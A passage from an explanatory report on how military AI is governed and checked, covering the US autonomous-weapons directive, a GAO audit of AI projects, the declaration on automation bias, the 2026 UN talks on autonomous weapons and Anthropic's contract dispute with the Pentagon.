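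The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. Allies use similar language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's military AI policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An inspector would have to decide what these phrases require before failing a system on any of them.

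The rest of the directive is easier to check because an inspector can look for signed approvals and test reports. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt, as are most semi-autonomous weapons. Weapons must pass realistic tests, and their operators must be trained.

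#### Software outside the weapon

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A guided bomb aimed at a building from an AI-generated list meets this condition once a person approves the building as a target. The directive therefore regulates the bomb but largely leaves out the software that proposed the building.

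Just Security says it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit in the directive. It also describes a problem with groups of targets. In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one, although no operator selected them in their new positions.

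CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Platforms such as Maven could then need the same kinds of tests and approvals as a missile. The Pentagon would have to decide which software qualifies, because maps and fuel calculators also contribute to attacks. One workable criterion would be whether the software nominates targets.

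The 2023 version of the directive requires AI in these weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes a little too far in saying that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

#### An update that was due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update, is dated 5 June, so the 90-day deadline was 3 September. The memorandum also requires a review every year. No new version seems to have been publicly announced by late November, although the Pentagon could have issued one quietly.

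A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. He also worried that a rushed update would weaken testing.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a passage that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the operator from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but provides none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select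 targets on its own.

#### What an inspection found

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, out of more than 300, to find out how such policies work in practice. Some of the projects identify targets. The office published the results on 14 October, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises them.

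The auditors compared the projects with six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo, one of which calls for monitoring. Most teams had at least begun to follow the principles. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. This may be partly because some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon had authorised ten posts in the office that manages education on the principles, but only three were filled by February.

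Ten answers are too few to represent 300 projects, and officials have some reason to describe their own work favourably. Still, the survey shows that an inspector can check quite a lot, including whether a requirement exists and whether anyone is responsible for monitoring. The survey did not test whether operators notice wrong recommendations.

### A declaration on automation bias

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it has a broader scope than Directive 3000.09.

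More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors. Russia and China have not joined. A state could satisfy the wording on training with an hour-long slide presentation. The declaration does not require a test with planted errors, which would show whether the training worked. It also does not mention algorithm aversion, so a course that taught operators to reject every system recommendation could satisfy it too.

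### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its existing protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia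 and Israel opposed this.

Russian objections to the procedure forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Ukraine, which is fighting Russia with large numbers of drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol (LB.ua, *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН*, 2026).

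The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It also pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The Assembly can act by majority, so supporters could move the talks there. States banned anti-personnel mines through a separate process in 1997. But a treaty binds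 only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty.

#### Where decision support falls

Dorsey notes that the UN talks have dealt only with autonomous weapons. She quotes a November 2024 draft that describes them as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks". Under that wording, Maven, Gospel and Lavender would be outside the rules as long as a person approves each attack. The draft sets no minimum for how much thought the approval needs, so an analyst who accepts a name after 20 seconds would count as having intervened.

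This could give a state a reason to keep somebody at the console who approves everything. If the state removed that person and connected the software directly to a weapon, the combined system would come under the rules.

A 2025 version of the draft asked states to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias, which would help people who supervise autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the experts kept the clause in 2026. If the definition leaves out decision support, the clause would not protect people who review recommended targets.

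Compliance with the rules would also be hard to verify. A drone may look the same whether or not it waits for an operator's consent, and a software update could quickly change whether it does. Inspectors would need to see the software and the records of attacks, which states are likely to keep secret. The convention has no inspection body, and procedural disputes prevented the November conference from reviewing how states were carrying out existing rules.

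### Limits in suppliers' contracts

Companies can also limit how a military uses the AI they sell it. Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons led to a dispute with the Pentagon, which insisted on using what it buys for any lawful purpose. After talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which pushed the company out of defence work.

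On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government by labelling it a supply chain risk (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026)). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different legal rule. The majority held that what Anthropic could do to its models mattered, not its motives (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

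The Pentagon could keep removing Claude in either case. The California ruling did not require it to remain a customer, and a government lawyer said the department planned to finish the removal by 30 September (Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*).

The ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have stopped Claude from helping to recommend targets through Maven, because a person approved the targets. A supplier would struggle to check whether a military customer kept to such a ban, since the records of each attack belong to the military. The supplier could build refusals into the model, which an inspector can test with sample requests. But the June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that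 American forces depend on.
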